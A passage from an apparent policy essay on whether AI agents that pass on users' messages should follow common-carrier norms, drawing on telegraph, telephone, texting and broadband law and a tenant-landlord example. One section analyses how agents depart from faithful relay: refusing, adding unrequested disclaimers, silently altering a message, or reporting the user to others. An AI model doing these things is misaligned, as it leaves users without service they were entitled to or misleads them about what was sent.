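# Should AI agents that relay content for users follow common carrier norms?

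## What is a common carrier, and when is an AI agent relaying rather than writing?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks for a person with some independence, such as reading a mailbox, filling in a form or sending an email. Much of this work is passing on what the person wants to say to somebody else. The agent may forward a letter unchanged, translate it, tidy it up, or write it from a one-line instruction. Sometimes it declines, adds a warning, or sends something milder than the person asked for. Whether it should do so is a new form of an old question about telegraph and telephone companies, which handled other people's messages in bulk and had little freedom to choose among them.

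In law, a common carrier is a business that offers to carry goods, people or messages for the public and must serve everyone on reasonable, nondiscriminatory terms. One can derive a carrier norm for AI agents from this law, under which an agent that relays a lawful message must pass it on unchanged, regardless of its own assessment of the content. An agent relays when it passes on content the user supplied, either word for word or after a change of form such as translation.

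### The working parts of a common carrier

A common carrier, in the usual definition given by North Carolina's Supreme Court in *State v. Gulf-Atlantic Towing Corporation*, makes it a business "to carry for all people indifferently". A haulier who bargains over each job is a private carrier and, as the Arkansas court explained in *Jones v. Ferguson*, need not carry anything without a special agreement. In *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the practice of serving everyone makes a firm a common carrier even if no statute requires it to serve. A firm that decides case by case whom to serve, and on what terms, is not one. The court also thought that a firm could be a carrier for some of its activities and not for others. It treated cable television companies as carriers for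 two-way data traffic on the channels they leased out, though they were not carriers in general.

Once a business has made the offer, it must serve anyone who asks. Title 47 of the U.S. Code sets out this duty for American message carriers, which must provide service on reasonable request, on "just and reasonable" terms, and without "unjust or unreasonable discrimination". The terms need not be identical, and the statute lets carriers sort messages into classes (day, night, press, government and so on) and charge each class differently. But the carrier may not interfere with the message. The regulator once tried to make cable companies open channels to the public. The syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Midwest Video Corp* (1979) gave three reasons why those rules amounted to common carriage: access was first come, first served, charges were limited, and the operator could neither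 determine nor influence the content.

In return, the carrier bears limited responsibility for what it carries. The Fourth Circuit's *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Lesesne* (1950) arose from a telegram to a state health official that blamed his subordinate for a death. The court accepted that a telegraph company may transmit even an obviously defamatory message unless its staff know, or have reason to know, that the sender has no legal privilege to send it. (A complaint to an official about a subordinate can be privileged if it is honest, but not if it is spiteful.) A company that must quickly transmit large numbers of messages for everyone cannot investigate each one first. This protection covers only the content of messages, and the law could be stricter about loss or damage in transit. *Off the Rails* (Ray, 2024) recounts that carriers of physical goods were in effect insurers, liable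 for loss or damage even if they had not been careless.

These parts are easier to list than to turn into a test. In *Uncommon Carriage*, Reid (2024) argues that the law of common carriage has never been coherent, and that calling a firm a common carrier often does little more than announce an intention to regulate it. Ray finds more order in the history, identifying two groups with different justifications: businesses that offered the public transport for people and goods, and businesses, including telegraph companies, that had accepted some government privilege, such as a monopoly or the power to take land for their lines. The dispute matters a great deal in a lawsuit over whether a company is a carrier, but less when asking which parts of the arrangement would suit an AI agent, since the parts can be judged one at a time.

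### From forwarding to negotiating

For message carriers, the D.C. Circuit added a second requirement, that customers "transmit intelligence of their own design and choosing", where "intelligence" means information. This requirement is the most useful one for deciding when an AI agent is relaying. A telegram is clearly of the customer's own design, but whether a message sent through an AI agent is depends on how much the agent does.

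Hancock, Naaman and Levy, in *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), proposed several ways of describing software that changes or writes messages on someone's behalf. The two that matter most for relay are magnitude, which is how much the software changes, and autonomy, which is how far it works without the sender's supervision. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025) puts these two on a grid, with the writing aid Grammarly in the corner where changes are small and the user keeps control. Magnitude can be roughly divided into five steps.

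A tenant whose ceiling leaks writes to her landlord and asks her agent to forward the letter word for word, so its claims and wording are all hers.

Suppose the landlord reads only Portuguese, so the user asks the agent to translate her message. Translation changes the message's form, as formatting and summarising do. The agent now chooses all the words the landlord will see, but it should not choose the claims. Summarising goes a little further, because the agent has to leave something out.

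Or she asks the agent to polish the letter. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) describes people using AI to make their messages more concise, professional or friendly. This is mostly harmless, but it is hard to change the tone without changing the content. If the agent changes "I will stop paying rent" to "I may need to consider my options", the letter is more professional, but the landlord no longer learns that she will stop paying.

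At the fourth step, she supplies no letter. She says, "Tell him I'm leaving," and the agent writes one. Her instruction states the main fact but leaves open the date, the reason, whether the letter is formal notice, and how warm it should be.

Finally, she asks the agent to get her deposit back. It now acts for her, deciding what to ask for, what to concede and what to keep quiet about. Liu (2026) notes in *Faithful Delegates?* that personal agents are beginning to negotiate this way over refunds, bills, deposits and sales.

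The comparison with a carrier fits best when the agent forwards messages and becomes weakest when it negotiates, partly because the user supplies less of the wording and partly because good service comes to mean something different. In Liu's simulated negotiations, a single sentence disclosing the user's limit cut the bargaining gain from 0.70 to zero on the benchmark's scale. Our tenant may well tell her agent that she would settle for half the deposit. An agent that passed this on, as a telegraph clerk would have, would be faithful to her words but would cost her the other half. Liu therefore scores negotiating agents on duties such as loyalty and confidentiality, which come from the law on people who act for others and are not part of the definition of a carrier.

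It also makes much more sense to excuse a telegraph company for a customer's words than to excuse a company for words its own software chose. Ordinary users seem to feel something similar. Hancock and colleagues cite an early experiment in which, when conversations went badly, people held their partners less responsible if AI had suggested the replies.

The D.C. Circuit, however, applied its own test generously, requiring only that the customer "explicitly or implicitly" determine the content of a message or the decision to send it. Under that reading, an agent that turns "tell him I'm leaving" into a letter might still be relaying. I doubt the case extends that far, since the cable systems before the court composed no sentences of their own. But it does show why the agent's autonomy matters as well as the magnitude of its changes. A polished letter is more clearly the tenant's own if she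 reads and approves it before it goes out than if it is sent unread.

At least one AI company has made this kind of distinction. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI's rules of early 2025 allowed a model to transform certain restricted material if the user had supplied it, except for sexual content involving minors.

### The parties, and four ways to depart from faithful relay

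A telegram involved a sender, a company and an addressee. An AI agent often adds a fourth party, a business that has built another company's agent into its own product. That other company, the provider, makes the model or runs the agent, and sets its content policy. The user is normally the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The recipient is whoever gets the message.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the deploying business (the "developer"), then the user's. Quoted text has no authority, so the agent should handle it without following any instructions in it, roughly as a carrier handles cargo. OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, and faithfulness to human intent comes first in its October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and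 beneficial AI*. The division of labour looks much the same. OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

The ranking can work against the user. Suppose the tenant's agent is a repairs assistant supplied by the landlord's management company. The company is then on the recipient's side, and its instructions outrank hers. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know of the developer's instructions or share the developer's goals.

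An agent that does not relay faithfully can depart in four ways:

1. Refusal: the agent openly declines to pass the content on. The tenant knows where she stands and can send the letter herself.
2. Disclaimer: the agent adds a warning or comment that nobody asked for. A note that only the tenant sees costs her a moment's irritation. A note attached to the letter tells the landlord that her own agent has doubts about her.
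3. Silent alteration: the agent changes the meaning or force of the message and does not tell her. She believes she has said something that she has not said.
4. Reporting: the agent tells someone else about her message, perhaps the provider's staff, the police or the landlord. It may do this even while delivering the letter word for word.

An agent can also alter a message by accident, without anyone noticing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated delegated work in 52 professional fields and found that even the leading models of the time corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over long workflows, through sparse but severe errors that built up unnoticed. Relaying one short letter leaves far less room for such errors than a long chain of edits does, so the figure is not an error rate for messages. But if an agent drops the deadline from a tenant's letter,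 the omission harms her just as much when it is accidental.

Three of the four departures conflict with the carrier's duties. Refusing to send the letter breaks the duty to serve, and adding a disclaimer or altering the letter breaks the ban on influencing content. But reporting breaks none of the duties listed above, because none of them requires secrecy. Anyone who wants agents to keep users' messages confidential needs a further argument. Asking the tenant a question before sending is not a departure, since the decision stays with her. OpenAI wants its models to take extra care over actions that are hard to reverse, and gives sending an email as an example.

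### Three questions that people run together

"Should AI agents be common carriers?" can mean at least three things.

Saying that AI agents should follow common carrier norms can mean that the law should impose a duty to carry. This raises the questions of who has the power to impose that duty and whether the U.S. Constitution's protection of free speech prevents it. In the cable case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the regulator could not create such a duty without authority from Congress.

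Someone who does not want such a law may still think that providers should adopt the norm voluntarily. A provider might have its own reasons for restraint, apart from any legal duty. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI explains that if its models chose which instructions to obey by OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A voluntary policy could still have legal consequences. If, as the D.C. Circuit held, the practice of serving everyone is what makes a carrier, then a provider that promised to relay every lawful message for every customer, and kept the promise, would give future litigants an argument that it had become one.

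The remaining question is whether any rule should operate in the model or in the system the provider builds around it. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as one part of a strategy that also includes usage policies and monitoring. A model handling one letter may have access only to that letter, while the surrounding system can count how many letters an account has sent that day and suspend the account. Telegraph companies faced a similar choice. The Fourth Circuit noted that Western Union told its employees to refuse profane, obscene or libellous telegrams and to refer doubtful ones to a superior, so a clerk was not meant to decide hard cases alone.

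### Five messages from a tenant

We can test any proposed rule on the case of the tenant with the leaking ceiling. In each version below, she asks her agent to send a message, and only the message, the task or the recipients change.

1. The angry complaint. She has written that the landlord is a greedy liar who has ignored the leak for two months, and that she will go to the housing authority on Friday. It is rude and entirely lawful. She wants it sent as written.
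2. The slur. She wants the same complaint translated into Portuguese for the landlord, and this time it contains an ethnic slur against him. An accurate translation has to contain one as well.
3. The accusation. She writes to the landlord's employer that he stole money from her flat. This is false, though the agent may have no means of knowing that. The message resembles the telegram in *Lesesne*, which also accused a man to his superior, and it could cost the landlord his job.
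4. The threat. She tells the landlord that if the ceiling is not mended by Friday she will come round and break his legs.
5. The 500 strangers. She wants the angry complaint, unchanged, sent to 500 people who have never heard of her or the landlord. No single copy is any worse than the letter in the first version.

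## Why did the law make message carriers serve everyone?

The duty to serve everyone is much older than the telegraph. Ray traces it to the public callings of medieval and early modern England, trades whose members offered their services to anyone who came: innkeepers, carriers, surgeons, tailors, blacksmiths. In 1348 a royal court held a ferryman liable after he overloaded his boat on the Humber and a customer's mare died. The rules of the time allowed claims for breach of a sealed contract or for violent wrongdoing, and this was neither. The judge allowed the claim anyway, because the ferryman had taken on a job and done it badly. Later courts treated anyone who offered a trade to the public as having promised in advance to do it with care.

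The law went further by requiring innkeepers and carriers to accept customers. Blackstone, whose eighteenth-century *Commentaries* became the standard account of English law, wrote that an innkeeper who "hangs out a sign and opens his house for travelers" has undertaken to admit everyone who comes that way. A traveller he turns away without good reason can sue him. By 1694 an English court had also held a carrier liable for refusing goods. If this duty ever covered other trades, it later died out for them and survived only for innkeepers and carriers.

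Judges explained the innkeeper's duty to serve quite well. In *Rex v. Ivens* (1835), an innkeeper had refused a man who turned up after midnight on a Sunday, and the judge answered that a late hour is when a traveller most needs an inn. Ray finds no case that explains the carrier's duty, which the courts assumed. So when American lawyers had to decide whether that duty applied to telegraph companies, they had no agreed reason for it to guide them.

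### The telegraph statutes and what Congress added

State legislatures required telegraph companies to handle messages impartially without waiting for a theory of why they should. Dwight's *The Law of Telegraphs and Telegrams* (1865) called the state telegraph statutes "strikingly similar" and supposed they had a single source. Indiana's statute, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Western Union v. Pendleton* (1887), required companies to transmit messages "with impartiality and good faith" and in the order they received them. A company that failed to send a message, or sent it out of turn, owed $100 to the person whose message it had neglected. New York also required companies to accept messages from other telegraph lines, though they did not have to carry messages for a direct competitor, as the New York Court of Common Pleas explained in 1873.

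The states had added a fixed penalty and a rule about whose message went first, but they could enforce delivery rules only within their own borders. In *Pendleton* the Supreme Court held that Indiana could not enforce its delivery rules for a telegram sent to Iowa, because commerce between states was a matter for Congress.

Congress first imposed this duty on companies that had received federal subsidies for their railroad or telegraph lines. An 1888 act in the U.S. Code required them to provide "equal facilities to all, without discrimination". In 1910 Congress extended *The Interstate Commerce Act*, originally a railroad law, to all telegraph, telephone and cable companies that sent messages across state lines or abroad, whether or not they were subsidised. The act said these companies "shall be considered and held to be common carriers" for its purposes. In *Primrose v. Western Union*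 (1894), the Supreme Court had held that telegraph companies were not common carriers. But that case was about whether a telegraph company was liable for a garbled message as a carrier is for a lost parcel, while Congress was concerned with service and rates, so the two positions are compatible.

The Communications Act of 1934 moved these companies out of railroad law and put them under a new regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Section 201 made service on request "the duty of every common carrier". Section 202 also barred carriers from giving "any undue or unreasonable preference or advantage" to a person, a class of persons or a place, and from discriminating indirectly "by any means or device". A telephone company that disliked a customer's politics therefore could not cut him off or charge him a special price to drive him away.

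### Why these businesses and not others?

The oldest justification is that the carrier had offered to serve the public. Travellers rely on an inn's sign, and the California Supreme Court gave this reliance as a reason for innkeepers' special duties in an 1867 case that Ray cites. But tailors also offered their services to the public, and the law let them choose their customers. If the duty rests on a company's own offer, the company can also easily escape it by offering less.

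Monopoly seems to fill that gap for some businesses, but not for inns. In *Allnutt v. Inglis* (1810), the London Dock Company had the only warehouses where merchants could legally store imported wine. Because the merchants had nowhere else to go, the court required the company to charge reasonable rates for as long as it held that monopoly. But Ray finds no evidence that courts ever excused an innkeeper from the duty to serve because another inn was nearby.

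A third justification is that some businesses are too important to the public for their owners to have sole control over them. The Supreme Court used it in *Munn v. Illinois* (1876) to let Illinois regulate grain elevators, because their use affected "the community at large". State courts soon applied the idea to telephones, which Maryland's highest court called "indispensable to the commercial and business public". But importance does not distinguish carriers from other businesses that people depend on, such as those that sell bread. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the Supreme Court accepted that the phrase "affected with a public interest" meant only that the government may regulate a business.

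Another possible reason is that some carriers received special privileges from the state. Telegraph companies had to run wires across land they did not own, and legislatures gave them the power to take it. Opponents of one such law argued in New Jersey in 1881 that the state could not take private property for a private company's benefit. The court upheld the law because a company that accepted this power also accepted a duty "to transmit all messages which may be offered", whether or not the statute mentioned one. This explains the telegraph companies' duty very well and fits the 1888 act, but it doesn't explain why innkeepers, who had asked the state for no privileges, also had to serve everyone.

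Ray's solution is to treat the public offer and the state privilege as separate grounds that bind different groups of businesses. The public offer binds innkeepers and carriers of goods or passengers, because travellers and shippers are unusually easy to exploit. Railroads belong to both groups. The state privilege alone binds telegraph and telephone companies, because they never take possession of anything they could steal. Ray illustrates this with *Breese v. U.S. Telegraph Company* (1866), in which a transmission error turned an order for $700 of gold into one for $7,000. The customer wanted the company held to a common carrier's strict liability. The court thought it "little short of an absurdity" to class a bearer of "mere verbal messages" as a common carrier.

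This account fits the cases better than any of the four reasons does alone, and it explains why a telegraph company could owe a carrier's duty to serve without a carrier's liability for loss. Its weak spot is the telegraph company's duty to serve, the case that matters most for messages. *Primrose* based that duty on the company's "public employment", which Ray takes to mean that it was a business open to the public. Yet Ray also holds that under judge-made common law only innkeepers and carriers had to serve everyone, and that other businesses open to the public acquired the duty by statute. If so, it is unclear why being open to the public was enough to create the duty for a telegraph company. Perhaps offering service to the public mattered more for message carriers than the two-track account allows. This matters for AI companies because they offer their agents to almost anyone but have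 not needed the power to take land for telegraph poles.

### Newspapers and political messages

A rule that carriers must treat senders impartially also protects what senders write. A telegraph office that turned away a newspaper because of its editorials would not have been impartial.

Newspapers could get better than equal treatment. Indiana's statute allowed telegraph companies to arrange with publishers to send news of general interest ahead of other messages. The 1934 act, as codified in the U.S. Code, allows a smaller favour. A carrier may give newspapers the positions of ships at sea for free if the carrier's name appears with the report.

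It was harder to decide whether a favoured newspaper's rivals could demand the same favour. The Indiana provision permitted these arrangements but did not require companies to offer them to every paper. A company could therefore accept every newspaper's messages and still help some papers print the news first. Congress repeatedly took up this problem between 1866 and 1900, challenging Western Union and its ally, the Associated Press news agency, over what Blondheim's *Rehearsal for media regulation* calls the "telegraph-news monopoly".

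The evidence is thinner for political messages. The law professor Tim Wu told the *New York Times* in 2007 that Western Union had discriminated in the nineteenth century according to senders' political views, and that the common carrier rule was one eventual reaction. That may be right about the federal rule of 1910, but it can't fully explain the state laws, because Dwight was already comparing state telegraph statutes in 1865. Either way, refusing a message because of the sender's politics is a very clear breach of impartiality. Sitaraman shows in *Deplatforming* that the duty to serve was never absolute, but the usual grounds for exclusion he lists are things like unpaid bills, overloaded networks and harm to others.

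Customers who also dealt with a company's competitors were owed equal treatment too. Ray recounts that in 1901 a South Carolina telephone company refused service to a man who had broken his promise to use only its telephones. The state's supreme court held that the company had to serve him anyway.

### Verizon and the abortion rights group

The rule against interfering with telephone calls did not cover every message a telephone company handled. In September 2007 NARAL Pro-Choice America, an abortion rights group, wanted to send text messages to supporters who signed up by texting a five-digit number. The other leading mobile companies accepted the programme, but Verizon Wireless refused because it did not take programmes with content that "may be seen as controversial or unsavory to any of our users", Liptak reported in *Verizon Blocks Messages of Abortion Rights Group* (2007). According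 to MediaPost, the company told NARAL it would carry politicians' campaigns but not programmes about issues such as abortion or war.

A Verizon spokesman said the company was neutral on abortion and objected only to the topic. That is no defence under the carrier norm, because a carrier does not choose its customers' topics either. The programme was for people who had asked to receive the messages, so Verizon was not protecting anyone from unwanted texts. By refusing, it also gave up a set-up fee and a charge for each message. Legal experts nevertheless told Liptak that Verizon probably had the right to refuse, because the laws that protected voice calls did not apply to texts.

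Verizon reversed its decision on the morning the story appeared. Its spokesman blamed "an incorrect interpretation of a dusty internal policy", according to Liptak's *Verizon Reverses Itself on Abortion Messages*. But the company kept the power to block messages it considered inappropriate, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Verizon Reverses Itself On Pro-Choice News Texting Ban* (2007).

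Christopher Yoo, a law professor, argued at the time that competition would keep text messaging open without a carriage rule. The episode only modestly supports his argument. Verizon's competitors had already agreed to carry NARAL's texts, but Verizon still refused. It apparently changed its decision because of a story in a national newspaper, and most senders can't count on that kind of coverage. Without the reversal, supporters who used Verizon would have had to change phone companies to get the group's texts.

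### The 2018 decision on text messages

That December, eight consumer and public-interest groups asked the FCC to stop mobile companies from blocking texts in this way, as ABC News' *Should Cellular Services Block Unsolicited Text Messages?* reported. Twilio, a company that sends texts in bulk for businesses, filed a similar petition in 2015. The FCC rejected both in December 2018.

The Communications Act treats providers of a "telecommunications service" as common carriers, but not providers of an "information service". A telecommunications service transmits what the user chooses "without change in the form or content", while an information service can also store, process or transform information. In *Petitions for Declaratory Ruling on Regulatory Status of Wireless Messaging Service* (2019), the FCC classified texting as an information service because the network stores a message while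 the recipient's phone is off, breaks up long messages and compresses photographs. Twilio argued that these were minor additions to a service people bought to send their own messages. The FCC answered that customers wanted the additions and often preferred texting to calling because of them.

This is a narrow idea of what it means to carry a message. As the Supreme Court observed in *Primrose*, telegraph companies also changed the form of what they sent, because an operator had to turn the words into electrical signals. The FCC could reply that the Act makes an exception for processing that only helps run the network. That exception wouldn't cover an AI agent that translates a letter, because the translation is what the user wants from it. On the FCC's reading, such an agent would not be a common carrier under the Act, however faithful the translation.

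The policy reason was spam. The FCC generally forbids telephone companies to block calls, with specific exceptions, and it feared that applying the same rule to texts would let through too many unwanted messages. It noted that Americans had received about 30 billion automated calls in the previous year, and that unwanted calls made up around 60% of the complaints it received. It expected mobile companies to deliver the texts that customers wanted, because customers could otherwise switch to another company or a messaging app. The authorities could still use competition and consumer protection law against companies that misbehaved.

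Jessica Rosenworcel, the only commissioner to vote against the ruling, objected that a phone company now had the right to "censor the very content of your messages" (Axios, *FCC ruling gives wireless providers more power to block messages*, 2018). Before the vote, Senator Ron Wyden had cited the Verizon case as an example of what the ruling would permit (*Wyden Urges Protection of Text Messages from Unreasonable Blocking and Discrimination*, 2018). Public Knowledge, one of the groups behind the 2007 petition, called the decision "bad policy, and legally untenable" and asked the FCC to reconsider (Next TV, *FCC Asked to Reverse Text Messaging Title I Call*).

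The FCC's worry about spam was reasonable, but it does not justify everything the agency decided. Calls and texts differ in more than their legal status, so the number of automated calls is weak evidence of how a duty to carry would affect texting. More importantly, a rule could let companies block unsolicited bulk messages while forbidding them to block a message for its opinions. The FCC rejected even a bare nondiscrimination rule, saying it would interfere with filtering. That argument strongly supports letting companies block the tenant's complaint if she sends it to 500 strangers, but it doesn't support blocking the same complaint if she sends it to her landlord.

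### Broadband

The same two categories decided the much longer fight over net neutrality rules, which would stop internet providers from "favoring or blocking any legal content, application or service", in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *Can you hear us now?* (2007). The FCC adopted the rules in 2015 by treating broadband as a telecommunications service. It reversed itself in a December 2017 order that took effect the following year, and restored the rules in April 2024.

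Courts had upheld the FCC's changes of position because they deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* explains. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the new rules in August and struck them down on 2 January 2025, holding that broadband providers offer only an "information service". The Free State Foundation, which quotes the ruling in *Court Sets Aside FCC's New Title II Order* (2025), welcomed it as a straightforward reading of the statute. The privacy group EPIC regretted it in *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025), partly because the rules would probably have stopped providers from selling customers' location data without consent.

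This holding concerns the wording of one statute. It does not settle whether broadband companies owe the public something because of monopoly, importance or privilege. Ray would say they do, because of their privileges from the state. In practice, the ruling left the FCC with no general role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). State net neutrality laws, including California's, stayed in force. The federal duty to carry still covered ordinary telephone calls, but not texts or broadband, so an American's protection against a company that dislikes her message could depend on where she lives and whether she phones, texts or emails it.

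The European Union's 2015 open internet regulation covers internet access directly, so the duty does not depend on a choice between two categories. Providers must treat all traffic equally, whoever sends or receives it and whatever it contains. They may still block or slow traffic where the law requires it, to protect the network's security, or to deal with exceptional congestion.

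## When could carriers refuse a message, and when did they answer for it?

The duty to serve everyone always had exceptions. Sitaraman examined them in the American law of inns, post, telegraphs, telephones, broadcasting, transport, energy and banking, and found much the same exceptions in each. Some protected the service, some protected people from harm, and some enforced the law or the morals of the day.

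A company could protect its service by refusing customers who did not pay, who came when it had no room, or who would spoil the service for others. Courts and legislatures limited even these refusals. A Utah court stopped a telephone company from cutting off a home line over an unpaid business bill, and Massachusetts bars utilities from shutting off a home's heating supply between 15 November and 15 March. In 1922 a pipeline company defended its refusal of small batches of oil partly by arguing that they would contaminate larger ones. The federal transport regulator noted that the interests behind the pipeline also ran its biggest customer, and rejected the argument.

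Danger to other people was a stronger reason to refuse someone. A railroad could eject a passenger who pulled a knife, and Justice Joseph Story thought in 1835 that a steamboat could refuse a known thief before he had stolen anything on board. Sometimes the carrier had to refuse. A drunk passenger on a Boston streetcar pushed a woman and broke her leg, and in 1939 the Massachusetts high court let a jury decide whether the operator had been negligent in carrying him.

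Sitaraman calls exclusions based on morals or social norms the most controversial, and the history supports that view. These exclusions covered obscene books and lottery tickets, and Southern states also made carriers segregate passengers by race. Courts resisted some moral exclusions. In 1880, a railroad that had ejected a Black woman from the ladies' car argued in its defense that she was a courtesan. The judge told the jury that a carrier had "nothing to do with the morals of his passengers" if they behaved properly on the journey. Treatises of the period also ruled out refusals based on politics or religion.

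It also mattered whether a carrier refused one item or shut a person out. In *Hoover v. McChesney* (1897), the Postmaster General had stopped all mail to an investment company's officers because he believed they were running an illegal lottery. A federal court accepted that the government could keep fraudulent letters out of the post, but it would not let the Postmaster General cut a man off from all his mail without due process. Similarly, if an agent refuses one of the tenant's letters, she can rewrite it, but if the provider closes her account, she can't send anything through the agent.

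### Gambling and abusive calls

Illegal bookmakers relied on the telegraph for news from the racetracks. In *Hamilton v. Western Union* (1940), a customer sued after the company cut him off for sending them this news. Western Union's terms banned illegal use, but the federal court in Ohio thought the company would have had to disconnect him even without that ban. It reasoned that anyone who knowingly helps a scheme to break the law risks prosecution. In 1950, Florida's Supreme Court upheld a state law against supplying wires for gambling. It said the telegraph, unlike newspapers, was fast enough to make bookmaking workable.

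However, *Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?* (Volokh, 2021) cites decisions from 1949 and 1957 that stopped telephone companies from excluding customers they merely suspected of gambling. A New York court had held in 1945 that a company could not refuse someone a telephone because of bad character or illegal acts unconnected with the line. Sitaraman finds a related distinction between customers who use a service mainly for crime and those who do so incidentally. A bookmaker would fall into the first group, and someone who once places a bet by telephone would fall into the second.

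Congress later took most of the judgement away from the companies. Under a federal gambling statute, a carrier must disconnect a customer's line, after reasonable notice, if a law enforcement agency tells it in writing that the customer is using the line for illegal gambling. The carrier owes no damages for obeying, and the customer can ask a court or regulator to restore the service. This is sensible because the police, unlike the telephone company, have investigators. The statute is also narrow, since it lets the authorities close a line that serves an illegal business but gives the company no general power to judge what customers say.

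Companies had more freedom to cut off a customer who abused other customers. In 1909 Iowa's Supreme Court let a telephone company disconnect a man on a party line, a single line shared by several households. He had broken into his neighbours' conversations and used indecent language, and he carried on after the company warned him. But the court said that companies should make "some allowance" for "the infirmities of human nature" and should normally warn a customer first. In 1982 a federal appeals court similarly upheld the disconnection of a Minnesota man who kept making abusive calls after a formal warning, even though the company had given him no hearing.

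Under these cases, a company could cut off someone who persistently threatened people by telephone, so the tenant's threat to break the landlord's legs falls within a familiar exception to the duty to carry messages. The tenant's angry complaint does not, because the Iowa court expected companies to put up with some bad temper.

### Recorded sexual messages

In the 1980s, callers could pay to hear a recorded sexual message by phone, and the message business and the telephone company shared the fee. Carlin Communications sold such messages in Phoenix over a dial-a-message network run by Mountain Bell, the regional telephone company. Mountain Bell ended the service in 1985 after receiving hostile letters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Firm May Bar Sex Messages, U.S. Court Rules*. Carlin sued, and a district court ordered the company to carry the messages.

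In *Carlin Communications, Inc. v. the Mountain States Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1987), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned that order. A county prosecutor had threatened to charge Mountain Bell, and the court held that the state could not use such a threat to suppress speech through a private company. But the court let Mountain Bell keep its own policy against adult messages, even though the company was a public utility. The California Public Utilities Commission (1988) cited the ruling when Pacific Bell's plans raised the same issue. It explained that its content-neutrality rule bound only the commission, and that telephone companies could set content policies for recorded messages if they obeyed state and federal law.

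*Carlin* is the best precedent for a carrier that wants its own content policy, but the decision did not let Mountain Bell interrupt private calls because the company disliked what people were saying. The case involved a recording that thousands of people could dial in to hear. Sitaraman cites Jerome Barron, a law professor, who observed that this was more like a radio broadcast than a conversation. Volokh maintains that a telephone company cannot cancel even the Ku Klux Klan's publicly advertised recruiting number, and that parcel carriers cannot refuse an extremist publisher's books. In his view, a carrier that wants to express an opinion can put it in a leaflet with the bill.

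Congress had less freedom than Mountain Bell to keep messages off the telephone. In 1988 it banned all obscene and indecent commercial telephone messages, and Sable Communications, a Los Angeles affiliate of Carlin, challenged the law. In *Sable Communications of Cal., Inc. v. FCC* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld the ban on obscene messages but struck down the ban on indecent ones. Justice White wrote for the Court that adults have a constitutional right to indecent speech that is not obscene, and that the government could protect children only by the least restrictive means. The FCC had already tried several methods, including credit card payment, access codes, and scrambled messages with descramblers sold only to adults.

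Under the two decisions together, a telephone company could keep a message off a dial-a-message network even if the message was lawful and Congress had no power to ban it. "Carry everything lawful" is therefore stricter than the rule the courts imposed on that kind of service, though it is close to what they expected for ordinary calls.

### Robocalls and unwanted post

Automated calls raised a different problem, since they were a nuisance mainly because there were so many of them. In the early 1990s, an automated call could keep the line busy after the person who answered had hung up. In one case Sitaraman mentions, this stopped a mother from calling emergency services for her child, who survived. Congress responded in 1991 by banning many automated calls made without the recipient's consent. People could sue the callers, but Sitaraman reports that lawsuits did not control the problem.

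The FCC then began to let telephone companies block calls themselves. In 2017 it allowed them to block calls from numbers that could not be genuine, such as numbers no company had assigned. The TRACED Act of 2019 pushed the agency to go further, and rules adopted the next year protected companies from liability if they used reasonable analysis to identify unwanted calls. A company could look for signs such as a burst of very short calls from one number. It had to apply its methods without discrimination and let customers opt out, and it could not block calls to emergency services.

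The companies also had to deal with calls they blocked by mistake. The FCC required them to offer a contact point where callers could complain free of charge, to report on the complaint within 24 hours, and to stop blocking promptly if the caller was right. It later required them to send a signal back through the network so that a caller could learn that a company had blocked the call. Without that signal, a clinic whose appointment reminders were blocked might think its patients were not answering.

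This is the closest precedent for the tenant's 500 letters to strangers. A filter that counts messages will sometimes be wrong, so notice and a quick way to complain are important.

Another solution is to let the recipient decide. Under a 1967 law, a householder who received an advertisement he considered sexually provocative could have the Post Office order the sender to stop writing to him. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), companies in the mailing business argued that this violated their freedom of speech, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a mailer's right to communicate "must stop at the mailbox of an unreceptive addressee". The householder's judgment did not have to be reasonable. Burger accepted that someone could use the law to stop a catalogue of dry goods, and he thought this better than having an official decide which advertisements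 were offensive. If a sender ignored the order, the Post Office had to offer a hearing before the government went to court to enforce it.

The recipient's power did not pass to the carrier. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Post Office had held back what the law called communist political propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court found this unconstitutional, because people should not have to ask for their own mail. An addressee may therefore refuse a sender's post, but the Post Office may not presume that he would want to. If these cases are a guide, an agent should respect a landlord's request to stop forwarding strangers' complaints, but it should not hold back the tenant's letter because it expects him to find it upsetting. (A landlord may of course have legal duties to his own tenant that he cannot escape by refusing her letters.)

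### Who pays for a libel?

A carrier that must accept nearly every message will carry some lies. Under *Lesesne*, a telegraph company's protection depended on what its staff knew about the sender's privilege. An earlier case shows how much a clerk would have to know before the company lost that protection.

On 30 September 1936, someone brought a 1,461-word telegram to a Western Union branch in Boston. It was signed "Robert Robinson" and addressed to Father Charles Coughlin in Michigan. It made plainly defamatory statements about Thomas O'Brien, who was running for the Senate and the vice-presidency on Coughlin's advice. Western Union sent the telegram within an hour, and O'Brien sued the company for libel.

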